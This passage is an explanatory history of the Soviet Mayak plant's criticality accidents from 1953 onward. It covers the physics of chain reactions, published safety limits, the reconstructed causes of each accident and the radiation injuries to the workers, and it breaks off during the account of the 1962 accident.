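# The Soviet Mayak criticality accidents and secrecy as a barrier to safety learning

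## What is a criticality accident, and what was Mayak?

A criticality accident is an unintended, self-sustaining fission chain reaction that releases a burst of neutrons and gamma rays. Specialists call it a process accident when it happens during the chemical handling of uranium or plutonium rather than in a reactor or a planned experiment. Mayak, a complex in the southern Urals that made plutonium for Soviet nuclear weapons, had seven process accidents between 1953 and 1968, more than any other site. The Soviet authorities kept them secret, and outsiders learned of them only in the 1990s. The fullest account is *A Review of Criticality Accidents* (2000) by McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues. Specialists at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, wrote it with specialists from the Institute of Physics and Power Engineering (IPPE) in Obninsk, which oversees criticality safety at the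 Russian production sites.

### Fission and the chain reaction

Some heavy atomic nuclei split when a neutron strikes them. Uranium-235 and plutonium-239 do so readily, and physicists call such materials fissile. Each split, or fission, releases energy, radiation and two or three new neutrons. Some of these neutrons escape the material, and nuclei absorb others without splitting. If, on average, exactly one neutron from each fission causes another fission, the reaction continues at a steady rate and the material is critical.

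Engineers express this balance as a multiplication factor, k. *Nuclear Safety Guide* (Thomas, 1978), a handbook for American plants, defines k as the rate at which fission produces neutrons divided by the rate at which the system loses them. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1.

The growth can be very fast. In a solution, one generation of neutrons lasts about a ten-thousandth of a second, so a population that grew by 1 percent per generation would grow about 21,000-fold in a tenth of a second. The reaction is usually slower because a small share of the neutrons, less than 1 percent, emerges late, from fission fragments that take seconds or longer to decay. As long as the reaction needs these late neutrons, their delay limits how fast power rises. Once the neutrons released at the instant of fission can sustain the reaction on their own, the material is prompt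 critical, and power rises within fractions of a second.

### Why there is no single critical mass

The critical mass is the smallest amount of fissile material that can sustain a chain reaction, and it depends heavily on circumstances. Size matters because neutrons escape through the surface. A sphere of radius r has a surface-to-volume ratio of 3/r, so doubling the radius halves the surface area per liter. A large lump therefore loses a smaller share of its neutrons than a small one.

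Water has a stronger effect. Neutrons leave a fission at high speed, but slow neutrons are much better at causing the next one. A hydrogen nucleus weighs almost the same as a neutron, so a neutron that hits one loses much of its speed. Dissolving plutonium in water surrounds every plutonium atom with hydrogen and cuts the amount needed for criticality to roughly a tenth. The limits Thomas gives show how large the difference is. Each assumes a single vessel surrounded by water, and each is enough by itself to keep the contents below critical.

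| Limit | Uranium-235 | Plutonium-239 |
|---|---|---|
| Mass, as solid metal | 20.1 kg | 4.9 kg |
| Mass, dissolved in water | 0.76 kg | 0.51 kg |
| Diameter of a pipe of any length, filled with solution | 13.9 cm | 15.7 cm |
| Thickness of a slab of any area, filled with solution | 4.6 cm | 5.8 cm |
| Concentration, in any amount of solution | 11.5 g per liter | 7.0 g per liter |

Hydrogen also absorbs a few neutrons, which explains the last row. A very thin solution has so much hydrogen for each fissile atom that it absorbs too many neutrons for any quantity to become critical. From solid metal to very thin solution, the critical mass falls to a minimum of a few hundred grams and then rises without limit. Adding water can therefore bring a thick sludge closer to criticality, but it takes a weak solution further away.

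Nearby objects matter too, because they bounce escaping neutrons back. Concrete floors and cooling jackets do this, and so do human bodies, which are mostly water. In the 1999 accident at Tokaimura in Japan, a uranium solution stayed critical, on and off, for about 20 hours. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Tokaimura Criticality Accident 1999*, the reaction stopped when workers drained the cooling water from around the tank, leaving the uranium in place. *Criticality safety in the handling of fissile material* (2022), the current guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), also lists temperature, chemical form, neutron-absorbing materials and the movement of liquids among the factors.

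### The same solution in a pipe and in a tank

Shape is the factor that plant designers can fix permanently. Investigators at Mayak worked out in 1953 that one of the plant's steel vessels, 40 centimeters across, would become critical with 30 liters of solution containing 825 grams of plutonium. That volume fills the vessel to a depth of about 24 centimeters, giving the liquid a compact shape with a surface area of roughly 5,500 square centimeters.

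The same 30 liters in a pipe 15 centimeters across would form a column 1.7 meters tall with about 8,400 square centimeters of surface. The amount and concentration of plutonium would be unchanged, but no neutron would start more than 7.5 centimeters from the wall, and too many would escape for the reaction to continue. Another 30 liters would only lengthen the column, adding more wall for neutrons to escape through, so the table gives a diameter for the pipe but no length. Engineers say that such a pipe has a favorable geometry and that the wide tank has an unfavorable one.

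Favorable geometry is not a complete protection, since several narrow vessels standing close together exchange neutrons and can become critical as a group. A wide tank may also be safe while the liquid in it is shallow. McLaughlin and colleagues estimate that solution whose depth is 0.18 of its width needs about four times the mass that a sphere would to become critical. But the liquid's shape can change. At Los Alamos in December 1958, an operator switched on the stirrer of a large tank in which plutonium had collected in a floating layer of solvent. According to Thomas, the stirrer thickened the middle of the layer enough to set off a chain reaction, and the operator died 36 hours later.

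Operators who use large tanks have other ways to prevent a criticality accident. They can limit the mass of fissile material in each vessel or batch, keep the solution too dilute to sustain a chain reaction, or pack the tank with boron glass, which absorbs neutrons. Mass and concentration limits work only if somebody measures and records the contents correctly every time. Thomas recommends relying on the dimensions of equipment wherever practicable, and cites three accidents, at Los Alamos, Hanford and Windscale in Britain, in which control by concentration failed although the operators had believed it secure.

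### What an excursion does

A surge of the chain reaction is called an excursion, and a single accident may have several. In a solution, an excursion typically begins with a sharp spike of power. Fission fragments heat the liquid and break water molecules apart, which fills the solution with small gas bubbles. The liquid swells, more neutrons leak out, and the reaction shuts down. When the bubbles escape, the solution becomes critical again if nothing else has changed, and it produces another, weaker spike. In French experiments that imitated such accidents, the spikes came about 10 to 20 seconds apart and settled toward a steady level.

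The reaction ends for good when something alters the conditions. Often the gas throws part of the liquid out of the vessel, or boiling drives off water. In a 1962 accident at Hanford, an American plutonium site, the reaction continued for 37 hours before enough water had boiled away. A quiet vessel can therefore still be dangerous, because a person who comes back to move or stir it may restart the reaction.

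A criticality accident releases a modest amount of energy. Thomas equates 3 × 10¹⁶ fissions with one megajoule, so the 10¹⁷ fissions of a typical accident release enough heat to bring ten liters of water from room temperature to the boil. The seven Mayak accidents ranged from about 1 to 5.5 × 10¹⁷ fissions. A bomb releases far more energy because its design drives the material together and holds it there longer, whereas in a tank the first surge pushes the solution apart. McLaughlin and colleagues found no damaged equipment in any of the 22 process accidents they reviewed.

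The radiation, however, can kill anyone standing close by. The NCSD Education Committee's *Nuclear Criticality Accidents in the Workplace* (2020), a fact sheet from the American Nuclear Society's criticality safety division, gives a dose of about 20,000 rad at one foot from an accident of 10¹⁷ fissions, many times a fatal dose. The dose falls with distance as the radiation spreads out, and the French experiments imply something like 50 to 200 rad at four meters for the same number of fissions. The people who died in process accidents were within about a meter of the vessel. Serious but survivable doses mostly reached people within about five meters, though Thomas records significant exposures out to 15. A criticality alarm, a set of radiation detectors that signals immediate evacuation, cannot protect anyone from the first spike, but it does get people away before the later ones.

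Most of the radioactive material stays in the vessel or the room, so very little reaches the surrounding area. Only one of the 22 accidents, Tokaimura, exposed the public to measurable radiation. None of the roughly 200 residents evacuated from within 350 meters of it received more than 2.5 rem.

### What the doses mean

The accident records use two older units. One rad is 0.01 joules of radiation energy absorbed per kilogram of tissue, and 100 rad make one gray. The rem adjusts that figure for biological effect, since neutrons do more damage than gamma rays for the same energy, and 100 rem make one sievert. Even a dose of 1,000 rad delivers so little energy that it warms the body by less than a hundredth of a degree. The harm comes from damage to molecules inside cells, above all in bone marrow and the lining of the gut, where cells must keep dividing.

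As a general guide, a brief whole-body dose of 100 rad causes nausea in some people and a temporary fall in blood cells, and nearly everyone survives. About 500 rad destroys so much bone marrow that at least half of victims die within two months without treatment. At 1,000 rad the gut fails too, and most victims die within weeks even in hospital.

Individual cases vary widely from these figures. At the Oak Ridge uranium plant in Tennessee, five workers survived doses of 236 to 365 rad in 1958. At Mayak, one worker survived an estimated 600 rad but later went blind from cataracts, and another lost both legs but lived for 35 years after an estimated 1,000 rad. His injury suggests that the dose was very uneven across his body, which a single number cannot show. The Mayak workers who received the highest doses all died, one twelve days after receiving about 3,000 rad and three within a week of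 receiving about 6,000.

### Mayak

Surveys and building work at Mayak began in 1945, according to *Review of the current status and operations at Mayak Production Association* (Standring, 2006). Mayak was built to make plutonium, which hardly exists in nature. Its first reactor started in June 1948 and turned part of its uranium fuel into plutonium. In December a chemical plant began dissolving the spent fuel to separate the plutonium, and in February 1949 a third plant received the first plutonium concentrate to purify and shape into bomb parts. The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb that August. The workers and their families lived in a purpose-built town that outsiders could enter only with a permit. The town went by postal code names, first Chelyabinsk-40 and then Chelyabinsk-65, until it became Ozyorsk in 1994.

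Mayak is better known for an explosion in September 1957, when a tank of radioactive waste overheated and blew up, contaminating at least 15,000 square kilometers and forcing more than 10,000 people to move. That explosion involved no chain reaction. The criticality accidents happened in the plutonium and enriched-uranium workshops and left almost no trace outside them.

McLaughlin and colleagues list 22 process accidents worldwide up to 2000, with 13 in Russia, seven in the United States and one each in Britain and Japan. Seven of the Russian accidents happened at Mayak, and they account for five of the nine deaths from all 22. The NCSD Education Committee still counted 22 in October 2020, with Tokaimura as the most recent. Researchers have added some submarine and power-reactor accidents to the wider record of criticality accidents, but none of those was a process accident. McLaughlin and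 colleagues describe their list as complete to the best of their knowledge, but its completeness depends on what the four countries have disclosed.

Work at Mayak ran around the clock in four six-hour shifts, so a batch of solution could easily pass through several crews. Operators did much of the work by hand, connecting hoses, drawing solution from one vessel to another by vacuum and entering the volumes in a log. According to McLaughlin and colleagues, the equipment in the uranium workshop was designed primarily to move large amounts of material, and favorable geometry was secondary. The plutonium vessels of 1953 were 40 centimeters across and held about six and a half times as much solution per centimeter of height as a pipe at Thomas's limit of 15.7 centimeters. Some uranium vessels were 75 centimeters across, more than five times the safe diameter for that material.

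The safety of such vessels depended on mass limits. The limit for the plutonium vessels was 500 grams, almost the same as the 0.51 kilograms that Thomas gave a quarter of a century later, so it was reasonable. But Thomas warns that limits of this kind leave no allowance for mistakes such as putting two batches into one vessel. At Mayak, 825 grams were enough for criticality, and two full batches would have come to 1,000 grams.

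## What happened in the accidents of 1953, 1957 and 1958?

Mayak had its first three criticality accidents within five years, one with plutonium and two with highly enriched uranium. In 1953 operators ignored the mass limit and relied on a log that was wrong. In 1957 the operator kept to the limit, but uranium from many batches had collected in a vessel that nobody could see into. In 1958 experimenters who understood chain reactions lifted a wide tank to pour it out, and the liquid inside changed shape. Nearly everything publicly known about how these events unfolded comes from McLaughlin and colleagues, who drew on the original Russian notes and conversations with people who had personal knowledge of the accidents.

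### 15 March 1953: an unrecorded transfer

Plutonium reached the staging area of the plutonium building as a nitrate solution, after several purification steps. Operators mixed and diluted the solution, measured its volume, took samples and stored it until they could send it on. They sent back any batch that failed the purity test. The area had 15 identical steel vessels, each 40 centimeters across and 32 centimeters high, with a capacity of 40 liters. The plant had installed seven of them in a row in a concrete cell three meters wide in May 1952. Seven were too few for the volume of solution, so the plant placed eight more in the corridor outside. Operators moved solution between the two rows by vacuum, through hoses up to seven meters long that they connected by hand. A glass vacuum trap caught stray liquid before it could reach the pump.

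The rules limited each vessel to 500 grams of plutonium and required vessels 2, 4 and 6 in the cell to stay permanently empty, so that no two full vessels stood side by side. Plates of cadmium, which absorbs slow neutrons, separated all seven vessels. The empty vessels and the plates reduced the exchange of neutrons between vessels. A staff physicist looked after criticality safety part-time, and the operators had no training in it. The staging area had no radiation instruments, and the building had no criticality alarm.

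On Sunday, 15 March 1953, the shift had written instructions to expect two deliveries of plutonium solution in the cell. The log showed vessels 1 to 4 in use, although vessels 2 and 4 should have been empty. Three of the four were over the mass limit, with 672, 567 and 566 grams. To make room, the operators planned to empty vessels 2 and 4 into vessel 18 in the corridor, which the log listed as empty. Even by the log's figures, this would have put 624 grams into vessel 18, which was over the limit.

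The log was also wrong. Somebody had already moved five liters from vessel 1 to vessel 18 without writing it down.

| Solution in vessel 18 | Volume (liters) | Plutonium (grams) |
|---|---|---|
| From vessel 2 | 10 | 58 |
| From vessel 4 | 16 | 566 |
| Total expected from the log | 26 | 624 |
| Unrecorded, from vessel 1 | 5 | 224 |
| Actual total | 31 | 848 |
| Critical point, as the investigators reconstructed it | 30 | 825 |

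The investigators never found out who had made the transfer or when. It brought vessel 1 down from 672 grams to 448, just under the limit, which may have been its purpose, though this is a guess. If the log had been right, the shift would have broken the rule without causing an accident, because the limit was set low enough that 624 grams was still about 200 short of the critical point. The unrecorded five liters took the total past that point.

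The match between 848 and 825 grams is partly luck, because the first figure is uncertain by 45 grams either way. McLaughlin and colleagues found that an isolated vessel would have needed somewhat more plutonium than this to go critical, and that neutrons reflected from the surroundings can make up the difference. Vessel 18 had about 17.5 centimeters of cast iron on four sides and concrete on the other two. This shielding protected people from the solution's ordinary radiation, but it also reflected escaping neutrons back into the vessel.

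One operator stood beside vessel 18 during the transfer, and the other worked in the cell. After the transfer, the operator at vessel 18 disconnected the hose. The solution foamed and gave off gas violently, and he could feel with his hands that the vessel was far above room temperature. The other operator noticed that solution had collected in the glass trap. The first operator reconnected the hose at once, and the two decided to draw everything back into vessel 4.

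Vessel 4 had the same dimensions as vessel 18, so moving the solution there could have restarted the reaction. It did not, which McLaughlin and colleagues attribute to the solution lost to the trap. Even a small loss could have been enough, because in the reconstruction the original contents were only one liter above the critical volume. The operators then added water and nitric acid to cool and dilute the solution, and divided it between two vessels in the corridor.

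The published estimate of the energy rests on temperature. After the accident the solution was at or near its boiling point, which implies a rise of about 60°C. If the solution needs as much heat as water does, 4.19 kilojoules per liter for each degree, the energy is

31 liters × 60°C × 4.19 kilojoules = 7.8 megajoules.

At 3 × 10¹⁶ fissions per megajoule, the figure Thomas uses, this comes to 2.3 × 10¹⁷ fissions. McLaughlin and colleagues give about 2 × 10¹⁷. The estimate depends on a rough observation of the temperature rise. A rise of 40°C, for example, would mean about 1.6 × 10¹⁷ fissions.

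The 2 × 10¹⁷ fissions used up only about 0.08 milligrams of the 848 grams of plutonium, since 239 grams contain 6 × 10²³ atoms. Weighing or analyzing the solution afterwards would therefore have revealed nothing unusual. The signs that something had happened were heat, foam and radiation, and the operators had no instrument for detecting radiation.

Neither man realized a chain reaction had occurred. They expected no harm to their health, chose not to report what they had seen and went on with the shift. They accepted a delivery of 15.5 liters containing 614 grams of plutonium and put all of it into vessel 5, again exceeding the limit.

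Two days later, the operator who had stood beside vessel 18 suddenly fell ill and asked for medical help. An investigation began only then. Investigators used experiments and calculations to work out the critical point. They estimated that the operator had received 1,000 rad and his colleague in the cell 100 rad. The operator was the worker who lost both legs and lived for another 35 years.

The immediate causes of the 1953 accident were the broken mass limit, the use of forbidden vessels and the unrecorded transfer. They led to an accident only because the vessels were wide enough to hold a critical amount. This fits well with Vargo (1999), who in *A Brief History of Nuclear Criticality Accidents in Russia* names equipment of unsafe shape as the primary cause of most Russian accidents, with personal errors and broken procedures as major contributors. Vargo drew on a 1997 talk by an IPPE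 specialist, and some of his figures differ from those in the fuller account.

### 21 April 1957: uranium that nobody could see

The second accident happened in a large building where Mayak processed uranium enriched to 90 percent uranium-235. The equipment stood in gloveboxes, closed cabinets with a window and built-in gloves that operators worked through. In the glovebox where the accident happened, they recovered uranium from liquid waste, one batch at a time.

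A batch usually contained a few hundred grams of uranium in about ten liters of liquid, in the form of uranyl nitrate, a soluble salt. The operator mixed it with oxalic acid in a heated vessel with a stirrer. The reaction turned the uranium into a solid, uranyl oxalate:

UO₂(NO₃)₂ + H₂C₂O₄ + 3H₂O → UO₂C₂O₄·3H₂O (solid) + 2HNO₃

Vacuum drew the mixture into a holding tank, and then it drained into a vessel with a filter fabric. The fabric held back the solid uranium, and vacuum pulled the liquid through it into a receiving vessel, a horizontal cylinder 45 centimeters in diameter and 65 centimeters long that could hold about 100 liters. A tube then carried the liquid to the neighboring glovebox. The chain reaction took place in the receiving vessel, where there should have been little uranium.

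As in 1953, safety depended on a mass limit, but this one applied to each batch. The limit was 800 grams of enriched uranium, of which 720 grams would be uranium-235. That amount of uranium-235 is slightly less than the 760 grams Thomas later gave as the safe mass in water. Operators knew the volume and concentration of the incoming solution, so they could measure each batch fairly accurately. McLaughlin and colleagues found that the operator in 1957 had followed the available procedures and broken no criticality rule.

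The limit on each batch did not limit how much uranium could build up over several batches. Heating in the first vessel lasted about ten minutes, and no instrument measured the temperature. The proportions of uranium and acid were also rather imprecise. If a batch was too hot or too acidic, more of its uranium stayed dissolved and passed through the fabric. When the liquid cooled in the receiving vessel, this uranium solidified into a thin, hard crust over much of the lower wall. Small defects in the fabric may have let more uranium through. Operators replaced the fabric only when they saw damage or when the liquid ran through unusually fast.

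The plant had a check that should have caught the loss. Operators compared the uranium that entered the glovebox with the uranium that left it as product. If the difference was more than 5 percent, they had to clean the vessels; otherwise they could start the next batch. But nobody added up the differences across batches. A full batch of 800 grams could leave 40 grams behind and still pass, so 85 such batches could leave 3.4 kilograms, roughly what the receiving vessel contained in the end. Mayak ran four shifts a day, so it could have reached this total in two months with one full batch every three shifts. The real batches were often smaller and their losses are unknown, so this calculation shows only that a dangerous amount could build up even if every batch passed the check.

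Regular cleaning was the remaining protection, and managers had weakened it two months earlier by deciding that flushing the vessels with acid would be enough. Workers had previously cleaned the vessels mechanically, which exposed them to contamination and stopped production. McLaughlin and colleagues consider this change a likely major contributor to the accident. Operators had no convenient way to look inside the receiving vessel, which had no instrument for measuring uranium. Radiation staff routinely checked for uranium from outside the glovebox with portable gamma detectors, but they reported no increase before the accident.

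On 21 April 1957 an operator was filtering what seemed to be a routine batch when the filter fabric bulged upward. Gas burst out of the filter vessel and threw some of the solid uranium onto the glovebox floor. The operator instinctively gathered it up by hand and put it back, and began to feel ill within seconds. Gas continued to escape for about ten minutes, by which time it had driven enough solution from the receiving vessel into a vacuum trap in the next glovebox to end the reaction.

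The building had no criticality alarm, and the operators had not been trained to interpret what they saw. The escaping gas and the sudden illness puzzled everyone in the room. About 15 to 20 minutes after the start, a radiation specialist they had called in measured intense gamma radiation from the receiving vessel and ordered everyone out. Five other people had been in the room until then, at varying distances.

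The investigators used two later measurements to estimate the number of fissions and the operator's dose. Five and a half hours after the accident, the radiation 1.5 meters from the vessel was still 18 roentgens per hour, where one roentgen gives a person roughly one rad. This radiation came from the fragments of split atoms, so the investigators could estimate from its strength that about 10¹⁷ fissions had occurred. The second measurement was of the operator's blood. Neutrons turn some of the ordinary sodium in the body into radioactive sodium-24, half of which decays every 15 hours. After 17 hours, each cubic centimeter of blood still had 245 sodium-24 decays per second, which implies about 540 at the time of the accident. From this the investigators calculated a dose of about 3,000 rad. The operator died after twelve days. The other five people each received more than 300 rad and had radiation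 sickness, but recovered without apparent long-term effects.

When workers took the glovebox apart, they found 3.06 kilograms of uranium-235 in the receiving vessel, more than four times as much as a full batch would contain. Some was the hard crust, and the rest was loose sediment, densest near the bottom. McLaughlin and colleagues model the material as a layer about 15 centimeters deep along the floor of the cylinder. A layer of that shape loses so many neutrons that it needs 2.8 times as much uranium as a sphere to become critical. The deposit's shape therefore delayed the accident while uranium accumulated.

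### 2 January 1958: pouring from a wide tank

The 1957 accident led the plant to make its own measurements. Mayak used many vessels of unfavorable geometry, and until then specialists had estimated their critical volumes by calculation because they had no directly applicable experimental results. The plant set up a small experiment, run by a dedicated team, in a separate room of the uranium building, close to the supply of solution. Three members of the team died in an accident with the apparatus after it had been in use for only two months.

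The team used a standard method for approaching criticality without reaching it. A small neutron source sits in the middle of the tank, and a detector counts the neutrons that emerge. Fission multiplies the neutrons from the source by a factor of 1/(1 − k), where k is the multiplication factor. At k = 0.5 the factor is 2, at 0.9 it is 10, and at 0.98 it is 50. As experimenters add solution in small steps, they plot the inverse of the count, which falls toward zero as k approaches 1. They extend the line to zero to predict the critical volume.

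The experimenters were well protected while they did this. They sat at a control panel a few meters away, behind a tank of water half a meter thick, and added solution from an overhead cylinder that held only three liters. A diagram by McLaughlin and colleagues also shows an emergency dump tank and a cadmium plate that an electromagnet could drop. This equipment did not protect the team once the measurements were over and they walked up to the tank of solution.

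January 2 was the first working day after the New Year holiday, and the team was on the shift from 13:00 to 19:00. The team had used smaller vessels in earlier experiments, and this was its first with a steel tank 75 centimeters across and one meter high, typical of those in the plant. The tank was bolted to a stand 80 centimeters above the concrete floor and at least 1.5 meters from the walls, so that the surroundings would reflect few neutrons back into it.

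After each experiment, the team had to drain the solution through a pipe into six-liter bottles of favorable geometry until the tank was empty, which was slow. After filling some of the bottles, the experimenters judged that the remaining solution was far below critical and decided to pour it out by hand. They removed the neutron source and its guide tube and unbolted the tank. Three of them lifted it and began moving it toward the containers. They saw a flash, and the solution shot up to the ceiling, about five meters above. They dropped the tank. They and a fourth colleague, who had been standing 2.5 meters away, went to wash and then to the hospital.

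McLaughlin and colleagues estimate that 58.4 liters were left, with 22 kilograms of uranium-235. A circle 75 centimeters across has an area of π × 37.5² = 4,418 square centimeters, so the depth was

58,400 cubic centimeters ÷ 4,418 square centimeters = 13.2 centimeters.

The tank thus contained 29 times the mass that Thomas considers safe in any shape, and it stayed below critical only because the liquid lay in a flat layer. Every neutron started within 6.6 centimeters of the top or bottom of the layer, where it could escape. The liquid had a surface of about 11,900 square centimeters, compared with about 7,300 for a sphere of the same volume. The layer was still nearly three times as deep as Thomas's limit for a slab.

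Tilting the tank removes this protection because the liquid runs toward the lower side. As long as the liquid covers the whole bottom, it stays 13.2 centimeters deep at the center and gets deeper along the lower wall. The upper edge of the bottom falls dry at a tilt of 19 degrees, when the tangent of the angle equals the depth divided by the radius (13.2/37.5). The liquid along the lower wall is then 26.4 centimeters deep, twice the original depth. Further tilting gathers the liquid into a thick wedge.

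Vega, Lane and colleagues (2015), in *Reactivity Effects at the Mayak Production Association, January 2, 1958 Criticality Accident*, simulated these movements at Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory. They computed how the liquid would flow if the tank tipped by 75 degrees in one second, and calculated k at each step. To isolate the effect of shape, they left out the floor, the stand and the people. The results agree with the simple geometry:

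| Tilt of the tank | k |
|---|---|
| 0° | 0.914 |
| 15° | 0.910 |
| 18.75° | 0.932 |
| 22.5° | 0.975 |
| 26.25° | 1.027 |
| 41.25° (highest value) | 1.157 |

Tilting the tank barely changed k for the first 15 degrees, but then k rose steeply. The solution becomes prompt critical when k exceeds 1 by the fraction of neutrons that are delayed, which was 0.0087 in this calculation. Between 22.5 and 26.25 degrees, k rose by about 0.014 per degree, so little more than half a degree of tilt separated critical from prompt critical. The experimenters would have had no time to notice the problem and set the tank upright again.

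Lowering the tank was also dangerous, even without tilting it. Vega and colleagues started from 59.4 liters, which gave k = 0.98 on the stand. Moving the tank off the steel plate beneath it reduced k to 0.942, because the plate had been reflecting neutrons. As the tank came down, the concrete floor reflected more neutrons, and the solution became critical 15.2 centimeters above the floor. The bodies of three people standing around the tank raised that height to 15.5 centimeters.

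Both Vargo and McLaughlin and colleagues attribute the accident to the bodies of the three men together with the change of shape, but the tilt was sufficient without the men. A flat layer loses most of its neutrons through the top and bottom, and only about a quarter of its surface faces the people at its sides. The men may still have contributed more than the figure of three millimeters suggests, because the simulation did not include people in the tilted position, where the liquid would have been thicker and perhaps closer to one of them.

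The absolute numbers are less certain than the ranking of the causes because nobody recorded how many bottles the team had filled or the exact chemistry of the solution, and the speed of the tilt is an assumption. Vega and colleagues think the men slid the tank to the edge of the stand and used the edge to begin tipping it. This is plausible because the tank and its contents weighed roughly 170 kilograms, but the men may have put it on the floor first.

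According to the same calculations, the upright tank would have become critical on its stand at 61.2 liters, less than half a bottle more than the estimated 58.4 liters it held. A sphere of the solution would have become critical at 17.5 liters, or at 7.1 liters if surrounded by a thick layer of water. To make the solution safe in any position, the experimenters would have had to drain another nine bottles. They had measured the critical volume for an upright tank on a stand, but they were about to handle the tank differently.

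Removing the neutron source probably made the burst stronger. A chain reaction needs a neutron to start it, and the team had left only a weak background of about 100 neutrons per second, or one every hundredth of a second on average. At the speed Vega and colleagues assumed, k would rise by about 0.01 in that time, more than the difference between critical and prompt critical. The tank could therefore move well past prompt critical before a sustained chain reaction began. McLaughlin and colleagues also suspect such a delay.

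The burst produced about 2 × 10¹⁷ fissions, as many as in 1953. By the conversion used for that accident, this is about 6.7 megajoules, enough to warm 58.4 liters of water by 27°C. But it came in a single pulse of 3.4 × 10¹⁵ fissions per liter. In the French experiments, the first spike was normally about 10¹⁵ per liter and reached several times that only when the power rose exceptionally fast. A fast pulse forms gas and expands the liquid too quickly for it to move gently, which explains how the solution reached the ceiling.

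McLaughlin and colleagues list among the causes the team's violation of the draining procedure and a stand that made the tank easy to unbolt. The written procedure did not specifically permit unbolting a tank with solution in it. They also mention a lack of awareness of how strongly a change of shape affects a shallow layer. The experimenters were the plant's most knowledgeable people on criticality, but this gap in their knowledge contributed to the accident.

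*Acute radiation sickness due to criticality accidents at a nuclear production facility* (Azizova, Moseeva and Briks, 2023) gives the medical histories of all four victims, identified by initials. McLaughlin and colleagues estimated the dose of the three men who held the tank at 6,000 rad, plus or minus 2,000. The medical study gives about 3,000 to 4,900 rad for one man and about 7,000 to 13,000 for the other two. L., who was 30, felt too weak to walk within half a minute and began to vomit after five minutes. He and M., who was 24, were disoriented within hours, and their blood pressure fell sharply. L. died of circulatory failure and swelling of the brain on the sixth day, and M. died on the seventh. B., who was 28 and had received the lowest dose of the three, died on the tenth day.

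The fourth member of the team, K., was a 33-year-old woman. Her dose was 600 rad according to McLaughlin and colleagues and between about 700 and 1,200 according to Azizova and colleagues. She had already accumulated 359 rem from earlier work at the plant, while none of the men had more than 10. She recovered within three months and went back to work at Mayak. Two years after the accident she developed cataracts that later blinded her in both eyes, and in 1982 she died of lung cancer at 58.

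## What happened in the accidents of 1960, 1962, 1965 and 1968?

Mayak had four more criticality accidents between 1960 and 1968. In each one, an alarm sounded and the staff evacuated to an underground tunnel. Nobody was seriously injured in 1960, 1962 or 1965, but in 1968 one man died and another lost both legs and a hand. Each time, far more plutonium or uranium was present than the workers' figures indicated.

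| Date | Limit | Workers' figure | Amount actually present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 December 1960 | 400 g of plutonium | 400 g | about 890 g |
| 7 September 1962 | about 440 g of plutonium | up to 300 g per batch | 1,324 g |
| 16 December 1965 | 300 g of uranium | 16 g | about 2,200 g |
| 10 December 1968 | 400 g of plutonium | 480 g | about 1,600 g |

The wrong figures had different causes. In 1960 an engineer falsified a log, and in 1962 the plant relied on an average that no longer applied. In 1965 a laboratory reported the wrong result by telephone. In 1968 a supervisor told his staff to remove the most important part of a sample before sending it for analysis.

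### 5 December 1960: a falsified log

Workers in this building recovered plutonium from waste solutions in three rounds of purification. In the first two rounds, they turned the plutonium into solid oxalate, drew off the liquid containing the impurities and redissolved the solid in carbonate solution. In the third, they filtered out the solid oxalate and sent it elsewhere for heating. A batch started in vessel R0, moved to R1 or R2, waited in a holding vessel and finished in R3. These vessels were 30 to 50 centimeters across, so none had a favorable geometry. Criticality safety in the whole sequence depended on a single limit of 400 grams of plutonium in R0.

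The waste contained only a few grams of plutonium per liter, so operators had to fill R0 several times to collect a batch. Each time they drew off the liquid, some plutonium went with it. McLaughlin and colleagues give the amounts:

| Delivery to R0 | Plutonium delivered (g) | Plutonium drawn off (g) | Total left in R0 (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 December, 160 liters | 267 | 51 | 216 |
| 2 December, 80 liters | 176 | 21 | 371 |
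| 2 December, 100 liters | 328 | 39 | 660 |
| 3 December, 80 liters | 46 | 24 | 682 |

R0 contained 371 grams, 29 below its limit, when the next delivery brought another 328. After the delivery of 3 December, the shift production engineer deliberately changed the log, for unknown reasons, to show 400 grams, the highest figure that did not reveal a violation.

The next day the batch went to R2, where the same engineer broke the rules again by adding 30 liters of solution containing another 115 grams. R2 now held 798 grams, and it would have held 515 grams even if the false log had been correct.

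The excess plutonium caused no accident in R2, where just under 50 liters of liquid diluted the plutonium to about 16 grams per liter. The second round of purification removed only 15 grams of plutonium and left the rest in much less liquid. About 19 liters containing some 894 grams of plutonium, or 47 grams per liter, reached the holding vessel. At this higher concentration, criticality required less plutonium.

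At about 22:25 on 5 December, an operator began to draw the solution from R2 into the holding vessel by vacuum. He was alone in the room, although the procedures called for two people. A radiation detector 4.5 meters from the holding vessel, set to respond at 0.11 roentgens per hour, soon started sounding on and off. The operator left the transfer running and went to tell the shift supervisor. Shortly afterwards the entire alarm system began to sound continuously. McLaughlin and colleagues think that leaving the room may have saved his life.

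Managers and specialists arrived within about an hour and identified the holding vessel from interviews, documents and measurements. The radiation in the room kept rising and falling by more than a factor of ten. During a low point, staff pushed a dosimeter into the room on a long pole and estimated 10 roentgens per hour at two meters from the vessel.

The vacuum was still running an hour and a half after the first excursion, and the staff suspected that it was causing the repeats. They thought each excursion released enough gas to interrupt the vacuum, which then recovered and drew in more solution. They switched the vacuum off, but the excursions continued. At about 00:15, three operators entered the room at another low point and reset the valves within 10 to 12 seconds. This let the staff draw five liters from the holding vessel into R3, which ended the reaction. They stopped at five liters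 because more might have gone critical in R3. The accident produced about 2.5 × 10¹⁷ fissions, and five people received between 0.24 and about 2 rem.

The false entry hid 282 grams of plutonium, which explains only part of the excess. The plant eventually recovered 1,003 grams from the vessels and bottles, but the true figures implied only 783 grams (the 798 in R2 less the 15 drawn off). The other 220 grams suggest measurement errors, perhaps together with solid left over from earlier batches. Vargo describes processing records full of errors and corrections, often with no name beside them. The total error in the plutonium mass sometimes reached 100 percent, although the procedures allowed only 20 percent.

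In Vargo's account, a technician found a discrepancy in the plutonium analysis, did not check it and went on with the transfer. His account has no falsified log. McLaughlin and colleagues' version is more convincing because it follows the plutonium from one delivery to the next. It also shows that the engineer knew R0 was over the limit when he added the 115 grams to R2, but anyone on a later shift who consulted the log would have seen a batch that just met the limit.

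### 7 September 1962: scrap richer than the average

The mistake in 1962 was a long-used estimate of how much plutonium was in scrap. Workers in another building turned plutonium into metal and cast it into ingots, which left scrap such as sand, slag and used crucibles. They stored the scrap in cans of about five kilograms and later dissolved it in nitric acid to recover the plutonium. They had no practical way to measure the plutonium in a can beforehand, so they assumed that it made up 1 percent of the weight, the average of earlier batches.

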